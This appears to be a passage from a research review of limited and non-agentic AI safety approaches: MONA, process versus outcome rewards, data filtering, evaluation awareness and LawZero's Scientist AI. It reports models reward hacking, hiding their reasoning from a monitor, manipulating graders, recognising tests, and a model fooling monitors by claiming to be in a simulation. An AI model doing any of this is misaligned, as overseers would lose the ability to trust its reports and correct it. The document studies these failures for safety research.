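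The monitor's penalty may not have been what taught the model to hide its reasoning in the loan experiment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still concealed it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

### What MONA cost and what it left untested

In the programming and loan tasks, the only rewards lost by using MONA were ones that the designers did not want the model to earn. The loan model, for instance, scored about as well as it could without using nationality. These tasks understate how much performance MONA can sacrifice, because the researchers designed them so that the strategies it rules out are bad ones. The method would also rule out good strategies that the overseer does not understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

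Nobody appears to have measured that loss in a demanding task. In an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, the podcast host Filan (2025) suggested training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expected it to become much better than people, since judging a good move is easier than inventing one. He made the same argument about research, where he often recognises a good proposal he would not have thought of himself.

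Filan also asked why MONA had worked in the programming task. Trivial tests are correct and easy to write, so a reward for correctness gives the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the AI grader was told to judge correctness but probably also favoured thorough tests, and that the team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. He thought this was realistic, since a human reviewer would also find it odd to see the same trivial test every time. MONA removed the pressure to write bad tests, but it still needed a grader that favoured good ones.

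The approval must also not depend on real results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the outcome as the approval. The trained model soon learned to influence the copy through tone, and the hacking returned. This restriction makes MONA take more effort to use, because it rules out several easy ways to score steps automatically.

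In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Heath (2026) examined how much the quality of the approval matters. Heath checked DeepMind's released results, then replaced the exact approval with a simple program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training method in Camera Dropbox | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
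| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from DeepMind's own data, so they confirm the published contrast but don't repeat the experiment. The third row is new, but it comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, while the original used about a million. As Heath pointed out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

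DeepMind's tests had better results with imperfect approval. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, they could still get good behaviour by letting the agent optimise over several steps. It performed badly if it looked too few steps ahead and learned to block the camera if it looked too many ahead. Lindner recalled that anything from about 5 to 15 steps worked in one such case. But random errors are easier to overcome than a consistent bias, because a human overseer who reliably misjudges one kind of plan could reward the first step of a hack every time.

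The MONA experiments tested behaviour that training rewards, and did not measure whether MONA produces a system with the short-range aims that Karnofsky wanted. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a model might pursue hacks for reasons it acquired elsewhere, such as a character its developers had given it. The experiments are therefore evidence about the gradual worsening of behaviour that Karnofsky feared, but they did not test the danger of sudden betrayal.

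The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct reward hacking. They expected the method to become necessary once important hacks escaped detection or developers could no longer fix them. They also thought it might be worth using earlier to protect a property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable.

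Lindner pointed out that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences was "kind of MONA already". It rates each response by itself, so what happens later in the conversation does not affect the reward. Companies had therefore been using a form of myopic training, though not as a safety measure. Training an agent on the final result of a long task is not myopic in this way. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day, then judging whether its approach was good. He wanted to see this tried in a realistic setting. His team had tried and failed because the agents of the time were too weak to train this way.

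### Marking steps and approving plans

Researchers have also used rewards for individual steps to get more accurate answers in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), researchers trained some reward models, which are programs that score solutions, on marks for each step and others on a single mark for the whole solution. They collected between 1 and 200 sample solutions per problem, and marks for each step produced clearly better reward models at every size of data set.

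Marking each step did better partly because a check of the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers suspected that their problems exaggerated this weakness, so they added a fairer comparison in which a large model judged the whole solution. Marking each step still did better.

This success is weak evidence about whether process-based training in Karnofsky's sense is safe. A reviewer can check a step in a proof, such as inferring *x* = 5 from 2*x* = 10, without knowing the steps that follow. But a proposal to email a supplier is good only if it is likely to help the project, so the reviewer has to predict its effects before approving it.

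The two methods also differ in how the training algorithm uses the marks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines process supervision as giving a reward at each step, and outcome supervision as giving only the total for a complete attempt. An algorithm that collects a reward at each step can still aim for the highest total, so it can favor an early step that makes later rewards easier to get. Lindner told Filan that this had become the usual meaning of "process supervision", although some people had earlier used the term for what his team called MONA.

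In DeepMind's programming and loan tasks, the researchers gave the ordinary agents exactly the same rewards for each step as the MONA agents. The ordinary agents still learned to cheat across steps, so the myopic use of those rewards must have prevented cheating in the MONA agents.

### The turn to outcome rewards

In January 2025, the same month as MONA, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely on outcomes and published the method. It first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a model that had learned to predict text. A later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the rewards as simple rules. One rule checked whether the answer matched the known solution or the code ran correctly, and another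 checked the format.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company therefore first trained the full model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, trained the model on more examples, and used reinforcement learning again to make it more helpful and harmless. This last round added rewards from models of human preferences, so R1 did not learn from checkable outcomes alone.

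DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, and listed this among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the company's reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that scores the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

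The first two reasons resemble the difficulty that critics of Karnofsky's proposal predicted for reviewers who see one step of a long project. Karnofsky proposed process-based training partly to stop systems from gaming their rewards, so the third reason appears to contradict his case, but DeepSeek compared an easily fooled scorer with outcomes that are hard to fake. A program can check a mathematical answer against the known solution, whereas a system trained on a neural network's score for each step can find many ways to exploit it. Measured outcomes are easier to manipulate in work without a reliable answer key, such as running a business or advising on policy.

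DeepSeek also did not test the kind of training Karnofsky had in mind. It scored reasoning steps automatically instead of having people judge a plan, and it did not report optimising one step at a time. Its experience shows that outcome rewards were more convenient and produced a strong model, but it does not show which method is safer. The model, R1, roughly matched o1, a leading OpenAI reasoning model of the time.

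To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping it in one language and accepted slightly worse performance on tasks. The result is one of the few published measurements of how much performance a large model loses when it is trained to reason more readably, although reasoning in a single language may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

By 2026 researchers were adding step rewards back, mainly to help agents learn. *ProCredit* (2026) explains that rewarding only the outcome reduces a long attempt to a single number, which does not show how much progress the agent made or when. Crediting the turn in which progress occurred improved performance, but adding progress to the score for the whole attempt did not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several hybrid methods, including one that combines scores for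 individual steps of code with the results of running the code.

These hybrids bring back rewards for individual steps without the restrictions that made MONA safer in its tests. Some calculate the step scores from the final outcomes, which MONA's creators warn against. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cautions that every extra reward gives the system something else to exploit. Methods published in 2026 therefore combined outcome-based and process-based training, as Ought had expected, but mainly to improve performance. Leading companies disclose less about how they train their models, so some may use stricter methods.

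### Removing knowledge from training data

The best evidence for limiting what a model knows comes from research on misuse. Anyone can retrain a model with downloadable weights (the numbers set during training), and retraining usually removes its safeguards quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the dangerous material would resist such retraining.

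They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To decide what to leave out of the training data, they had another AI list key terms from 24,453 documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A filter then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms.

The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8.4% of those in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless, which reduced the share removed in that phase to about 5%. The second program used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

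On one test of the dangerous material, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers observed no loss on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. The filtered models also resisted retraining on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training often fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. One leading safeguard of that kind lost its effect after retraining on harmless encyclopedia text, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

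This resistance is impressive by comparison but modest in absolute terms, since each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues thought an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing power, because the data set they used, together with its tests, had cost its creators over $200,000. They used small models that could not act as chatbots or agents, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the effect on a leading model's broader abilities may be different.

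Filtering did not stop models from answering questions well when they were given a scientific abstract that contained the answers. Combining filtering with a safeguard added after training helped, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied text containing the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues argued that this matters less for misuse, because a person who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly. But Karnofsky wanted the system itself to lack the knowledge, and for his purpose the result confirms that a developer must also restrict what the system can look up.

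Nobody appears to have shown that filtering can produce a capable model that does not understand human psychology or its own situation. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering might work less well for such knowledge because it suits precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text were less successful and sometimes made models easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Removing knowledge of how people think would probably take much more than 9% of the data and damage many useful skills.

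A model could still learn about its own situation even if a developer left articles about AI out of its training data. Developers later train most models to behave as AI assistants, and an agent's instructions and tools contain further clues. Filtering also has to happen before training, so Karnofsky's idea of leaving different facts out of different systems would require training each one separately, which would cost far more than the filtering itself.

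### How often models recognise tests

A system without situational awareness could not tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave nine leading models 1,000 records of AI systems at work, drawn from 61 sources, and asked which were tests. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of agents, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recount in *EvalDetectBench* (2026).

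The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen case of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

Li and colleagues built a newer benchmark with 746 records and tested 12 models on it. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, although Haiku is also a smaller model. Even the best score means putting the wrong record first in about 11 pairs out of 100. The newest models in the study were no longer the most capable by the end of 2026.

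The researchers also found that such measurements are easy to distort. The questions that drew the most recognition from one model could be nearly useless for another. All the models also tended to rate real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini, which could change the ranking. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, so their scores are better evidence of a general ability than the earlier scores were.

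Asking a model whether something is a test shows whether it can recognise one, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act differently as a result. Some models do mention the possibility unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

Other models rarely mention being tested, even when their internal activity reflects it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six downloadable models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary conversations, and found one in every model, with a score above 0.7 at the best point in the network. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness,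 and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did.

Heidari and colleagues could examine earlier training stages for two of these models. The pattern was already present after the models had learned only to predict text. It became clearer when developers trained them on example answers, then stayed roughly stable. Avoiding reinforcement learning would therefore not be enough to prevent the pattern.

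The internal pattern is weaker evidence than the phrase "evaluation awareness" suggests. The study compared real user conversations with standard test questions, which differ in style and subject, so a model might tell them apart by those differences without concluding anything about its own situation. But a model that can make the distinction already has much of what it would need to behave differently when tested.

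These results are strong evidence against the hope that capable systems will lack situational awareness by default. They leave open whether a developer could build such a system deliberately, since these models came from ordinary training, with no attempt to keep them ignorant. A narrow system that never sees conversations or descriptions of AI might still lack this awareness. General models are becoming more situationally aware. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

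Developers may be able to get some of the benefit of an unaware system without building one. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers found the internal signals linked to recognising tests, then strengthened or weakened them while the model was running. These interventions changed how the models behaved in situations that matter for safety. A developer could suppress the signals during a test to see what a model would do if it believed the situation was real, while leaving the finished product unchanged. This would make tests more informative, but it relies on finding every signal that matters. Heidari and colleagues tried to push models away from test-like activity, and this did not consistently reduce how often the models mentioned being tested.

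## Proposals since 2025 to build AI without goals of its own

Myopic training, process-based training and data filtering modify systems that developers otherwise train in the usual way. A more ambitious option is to build non-agentic AI, which has no goals of its own.

An early version of this idea used existing language models. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argued that people might safely get useful work from a model that only predicts text. The user "conditions" the model by supplying a context, and the model predicts what would follow. To get alignment research, the user might write the title and opening lines of an outstanding paper dated a few years in the future.

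Their main worry was that such a model might imitate a dangerous AI. To predict a paper, the model has to infer who would have written it, and the better the paper, the more likely its author is an AI. Suppose people write 99% of future papers and AI systems write 1%, but only one human paper in 1,000 is outstanding, compared with half of the AI papers (numbers chosen here for illustration). AI systems would then write about 83% of the outstanding papers. If the AI author would hide a flaw in its work, an accurate prediction of its paper would include that flaw, even though the model has no aims.

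Hubinger and colleagues suggested specifying a human author, or asking only for work that people could plausibly have done. They expected this to work up to roughly the level of very capable people, but not far beyond. The approach also becomes less effective as AI systems write more of the world's text, because a human author becomes less likely.

### Separating intelligence from agency

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a predictor that estimates whether a statement is true, rather than what someone would write. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described this "Scientist AI" in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Later that year, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

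Bengio thinks that AI systems acquire unintended goals in two ways. They pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by learning to imitate human writing, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, break agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
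- **Goal-directedness** is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others. A chess engine has it because it favours winning.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

LawZero wants to make the system as intelligent as possible while restricting its affordances and goal-directedness. The first restriction is a limit on use, and the second is built into the system. Unlike the narrow systems on Karnofsky's list, a Scientist AI could know about every subject, including human psychology and its own situation. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* presents this breadth as a way to keep the benefits of general AI. But the design gives up the protection that ignorance would provide, so its safety depends heavily on the absence of goals.

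### How the predictor would learn

The training would work roughly as follows.

1. Software labels the training data, a step that LawZero calls contextualisation. Most text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. Only proven theorems, program outputs and direct measurements go in as facts, in a different format.
2. The predictor learns to explain these records. When someone has claimed X, it must estimate the probability that X is true, along with other possible explanations, such as the speaker's motives.
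3. The training algorithm scores the predictor on how well its probabilities fit this fixed set of data. Nothing that happens as a result of its answers may affect the score.
4. Users then ask questions in the format reserved for facts, so that the answer concerns the world and not what a person would say about it.

The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

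odds of X after the claim = odds of X before × (chance of the claim if X is true / chance of the claim if X is false).

Suppose the members of a flat-Earth society would call the Earth flat 90% of the time whatever its shape. The probability of their making the claim if the Earth is flat, divided by the probability if it isn't, is 0.9/0.9, or 1. Their claims therefore don't change the odds that the Earth is flat, however often they repeat them. A model that learns to continue text would instead become more likely to repeat the claim.

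The facts in the data come mostly from mathematics, computing and science, while many of the most important questions are about people. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the facts mainly teach the system the language of factual claims. It would then have to use that language correctly in fields where it had seen only people's opinions. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), he called this a possible weak point, because the meaning of the factual statements might drift during training.

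The rule in the third step, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, addresses Bostrom's old worry that a drive for accuracy could become a drive for control. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor might learn similar behaviour if training rewarded it for correct forecasts about a world it could influence, but fitting past data provides no such reward. MONA also prevents later results from affecting the reward, but it lets an overseer reward steps that look useful for a goal, which Scientist AI training does not allow.

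Predictions can still influence events. If voters trust an AI's election forecast, naming either candidate might make that candidate win. Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor will be less accurate if it ignores its own influence. In the newer design, the predictor estimates what would happen if the system gave a particular answer, and ordinary software chooses among the possible answers by published rules. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that making these estimates accurate is an open problem.

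A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the predictor to assess. The generator does not have to be trustworthy because the predictor checks its output, much as a mathematician can check a proof from someone who often lies. This division would let the system help researchers come up with new theories without giving the predictor a goal.

### Using the predictor as a guardrail

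The most immediate use is to check the actions of ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance that the action would cause a harm that people have specified. If the chance is too high, separate software blocks the action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also recommends that the supervised agents plan only over short periods, which keeps a version of myopia as a precaution.

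The same check applies to the predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The formal version compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, using log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If answering raises the chance of harm from 1% to 30%, the log-odds rise by about 3.7. If it raises the chance from one in a million to one in 10,000, they rise by about 4.6, so this scale is very sensitive to rare disasters. The formal version also assumes that silence is the safe choice, which may be false in a medical emergency, for example.

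A guardrail of this kind might make different mistakes from the agent it supervises. Some monitors accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation, but a Scientist AI would treat the claim as something the model had written and separately estimate whether it was true. So far this advantage is only theoretical.

### The safety case of 2026

In mid-2026 LawZero published a formal argument for the predictor's safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of such a harm above a chosen limit. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Their main result is

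chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. After training, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is therefore at most *C* × *R*, and so is the overall share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small.

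The argument for a small *R* is that serious deception requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 risky replies. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If each error had an independent chance of 1 in 100, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Each false answer would also add to the training loss, because the design gives real weight to questions about harm.

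The paper stresses that these numbers are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the calculation provides little support for a tiny *R*. A single mistaken belief, such as the belief that slow emotional pressure is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If that belief had a 1 in 100 chance of arising, the whole pattern of errors would have the same chance.

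Rarity before training is also not enough. In his 2025 talk, Bengio estimated that random moves would follow a winning strategy in Go with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, yet Go programs find such strategies because training rewards them for winning. The safety case therefore depends heavily on *C* and the claim that nothing in the predictor's training favours dangerous predictors. Consequence invariance removes the most obvious training signal that could do so, but a less direct one would remain if some internal process that pursues goals also happened to make good predictions. Bengio and colleagues expect any accidental link of this kind to be weak, but they cannot calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Experiments could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove it.

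The argument has several other conditions:

- The predictor must learn from scratch, because an existing language model may already have picked up human drives.
- Nobody may choose the training data to steer the predictor's eventual effect on the world.
- With enough data and computing power, factual statements must come to have their intended meaning.
- Even the ideal predictor must be safe behind the guardrail over its whole period of use.

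The last condition is hard to meet because increases in risk that look acceptable in single answers can compound. If each of 1,000 answers multiplies the odds of a disaster by 1.01, the odds rise about 21,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to divide a total risk budget to future work.

The paper also gives a weaker result for readers who doubt the claim about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers approach the ideal ones, so the system becomes as safe as an ideal predictor. This result does not rule out the predictor being dangerous earlier in training.

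The safety case covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of a predictor. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not stop anyone from making the predictor part of an agent.

### Experiments so far

The safety case contains mathematics and informal argument, and leaves experiments on the predictor to future work. It sets requirements for the labelling software without providing a finished version. In the April 2026 interview, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment:

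- LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch, then compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.
- It would also retrain a larger existing model with the new data format and scoring rule, and measure whether deception declines as this training continues. This is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee.

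In LawZero's early work, almost any further training lowered the benchmark scores of most of the downloadable models it tried. Bengio suspected that the models' developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks, so a drop in scores after Scientist AI training might not mean that a model had become less capable.

In a related experiment published by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of models such as Qwen3-32B in two ways, one of which developers have used during training. The models could learn to tell the two apart, which suggests that a system might detect that it is being trained even without clues in the text. This supports Bengio's concern about situational awareness but does not test his alternative.

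### Turning the predictor into an agent

The podcast's host, Wiblin, said the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that "the world wants agents" and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio accepted that companies were building agents and that his earlier presentations had focused too much on non-agentic predictors. He said that after the guardrail, LawZero's next step would be an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee.

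In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio had already suggested that safe agents might start from non-agentic AI. The new work made that possibility a central part of the research programme.

For each possible action, software uses the predictor to estimate how likely the action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. It then picks the action with the best chance of success among those whose risk is low enough. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server with at most a 1% risk of losing customer data. Deleting all old files has a 99% chance of success and an estimated risk of 0.5%, but the true risk could be as high as 6%. A cautious system would compress the files instead, because that has an 85% chance of success and a risk of at most 0.4%.

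A search for effective actions can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and the agent considers a million such plans, about 100 will pass. An agent trained separately from the guardrail could become very good at finding them. Bengio proposes using the same neural network to choose actions and to judge harm, and training it not to push hard for success where its judgements of harm are uncertain. This helps only if the network can recognise where it is likely to be wrong. He said the guarantee does not formally depend on these uncertainty estimates, but the published safety case does not extend to agents.

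The extended system is an AI agent in the ordinary sense, because it pursues a goal through a series of actions. The software around the predictor restores affordances and goal-directedness, the two parts of agency that the original design restricted. LawZero hopes the system will still have no hidden goals. People would state the agent's goals openly and could inspect the code that pursues them, while the predictor would have no preference about the result.

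Such a guardrail would be valuable, but it offers weaker protection than a system that takes no actions. An honest predictor may correctly predict that gaining more computing power or avoiding shutdown would help an agent finish its task. Software that selects the most effective action will then favour these steps unless the guardrail classifies them as harmful. Bostrom raised the same problem about tool AI.

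### Objections about capability, cost and timing

Some critics doubt that the method would work at all. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that it falls short in both theory and practice, and that a successful version would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The second objection applies most strongly to the extended design. The main technical doubts about the predictor alone concern hidden goals and the meaning of its factual statements. LawZero has not yet produced the evidence that could settle these doubts.

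Wiblin also raised the old concern that systems that cannot act will learn less than those that can. Bengio replied that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative, and people or a guarded agent can carry it out. The predictor can also learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Because the predictor does not need to gather all its data itself, this answers part of Gwern's case for agents, but not his robotics example, in which a system improves by testing its own best attempts.

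Bengio even expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models, because it would reason in a more structured way and cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition kept companies focused on small improvements to their existing methods. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence that a Scientist AI would perform better.

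Bengio argued that the design can reuse existing network architectures, hardware and most of the same raw data, so training should cost about as much as it does now. A company that wanted a guardrail as capable as its agent would still have to train two models, roughly doubling the computing cost. Bengio suggested that a guardrail could be smaller because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also warned that an agent might outwit a less intelligent monitor, so companies may not be able to save money this way where the guardrail matters most.

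LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026 and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government help. Bengio estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He wanted to use small demonstrations to persuade companies or governments to pay for it. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, staff hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build LawZero's methods into their products.

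The objection about timing is harder to answer, because companies' models may become dangerous before LawZero has a competitive alternative. Bengio plans to release useful parts early, starting with a guardrail made by retraining an existing model, even though the theorem would not apply to it. He expected the agent to take longer, possibly years.

Wiblin argued that if improving current safety methods could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, it would achieve four times as much as a perfect solution that then removed the remaining 10%. Bengio replied that the two approaches are compatible and that even a 1% risk of catastrophe is unacceptable. His reply justifies spending some money on Scientist AI, particularly if current methods might fail, but it does not show that a company with only a few months to prepare should choose Scientist AI over better monitoring of its existing agents.

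### Rules against dangerous combinations

Two proposals from early 2025 would limit AI through rules rather than a new training method. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects to systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties could still be very powerful. A program that designs proteins might far exceed human ability without being general, and a broad scientific adviser might be both general and intelligent without acting on its own. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI, using the term more broadly than Karnofsky did, since some of them could act autonomously within a narrow field.

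Aguirre wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, enforced partly through security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. More limited systems would qualify for protection from this liability. The proposal responds to the adoption objection by making limited AI cheaper to sell and the most dangerous combination more expensive. A highly capable agent built on a Scientist AI would have all three properties, no matter how honest its predictor is, so it could fall under the stricter rules.

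In February 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users give a system more control. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model with no influence over what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself, with models that choose tools or repeat steps in between. They opposed building systems at the top of the scale and supported agents that leave people with meaningful control. They cited a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

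Their limit applies whether or not an AI has hidden goals, so it would also cover honest mistakes, which LawZero's safety case leaves out. It is hard to apply to programming, where the agent's whole job is to write and run code. A coding agent that asks permission before each command stays below the top of the scale, but it comes close to the top when its user turns off the permission prompts.

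## Whether competition or argument moved limited AI down the list

Karnofsky, Bowman and Hobbhahn do not appear to have explained publicly why limited AI lost its place among the main safety measures. The reason has to be inferred from when they wrote, whom they worked for and what they wrote about neighbouring subjects. Four explanations are plausible:

- **Competition.** Companies wanted to sell agents or feared falling behind, so planners dropped measures that would slow them down.
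- **Argument.** New objections or failed experiments convinced planners that limits do not work.
- **Replacement.** Other measures, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, seemed to do the same job more cheaply.
- **A changed question.** Planners began to assume that powerful AI would be an agent, and asked only how to make agents safe.

Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | When limits should disappear | Reasons authors should give | Who should drop limits | Technical results |
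|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Once agents sell, or companies expect them to | Cost, delay, customers | Mainly company staff | Limits cost a lot of performance |
| Argument | After a new objection or a failed experiment | Limits do not make AI safe | Company staff and independent authors alike | Limits fail when researchers try them |
| Replacement | After a cheaper measure appears | Another measure does the job | Both alike | The substitute works at low cost |
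| Changed question | When planners start to define powerful AI as an agent | Often none, since the choice never comes up | Both alike | Results on limits make little difference |

### Timing

Bowman's *The Checklist* is dated 3 September 2024, seven weeks before Anthropic released computer use and more than four months before OpenAI launched Operator, so neither product can have caused his omissions. The expectation of such products might have caused them, since Bowman wanted Anthropic to sell systems that could do any remote job soon after it could build them. Hobbhahn published his plan in the first days of January 2025, after the release of computer use but about three weeks before Operator.

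Karnofsky had already dropped limited AI from his own account. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published that July, he set out a four-part "playbook": alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. Alignment research could include limited AI, so the list alone is weak evidence that he had dropped it. But he also described how AI systems roughly as capable as people might turn out safe enough to use, relying on luck, accurate rewards, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and simple checks and balances. His 2022 list had included both checks and balances and limited systems, but this time he left limited systems out.

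Revenue from agents is a poor explanation for the earliest sign of the change, because commercial agents barely existed at that point. ChatGPT's plugins were four months old, and GPT-4 was still too weak for long projects. Karnofsky worked for a grantmaker, although he reminded listeners that his wife was president of Anthropic.

The dates are also evidence that old arguments were not the cause. Yudkowsky and others made the main objections to tool AI in 2012, in reply to Karnofsky, who still listed limited AI ten years later. The essay on process-based supervision was a newer challenge, but Karnofsky answered its main points without conceding them.

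The replacement explanation fits Hobbhahn's plan better than Bowman's. Hobbhahn relied heavily on monitoring written reasoning, which became much more attractive when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, nine days after the date on Bowman's checklist. Bowman could still have preferred other kinds of monitoring, such as automatic checks on a model's outputs.

### The reasons Bowman gave

Bowman's reasons were partly commercial. He wanted wide release so that other people could benefit and Anthropic could remain "viable as a business". He also said that staying close to the frontier was perhaps the company's top priority during the preparatory period, because a company without leading models would lose most of its chance to contribute to safety. On this view, a limit that leaves a careful company far behind also fails as a safety measure.

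Another reason he emphasised safeguards outside the model, unrelated to sales, was that he thought progress on them would be easier to measure. Researchers can build a deliberately misaligned model, let it try to get past the safeguards and count how often it succeeds. Myopia is much harder to confirm from a system's behaviour.

Bowman also proposed testing a company's safety rules by asking whether they would still work if a rival adopted them and put someone who dismissed AI risk in charge. Such a person could run a monitor and report the result as instructed, but might not look hard for signs that a model has long-term goals. Measures that outsiders can check therefore do better on this test, regardless of cost.

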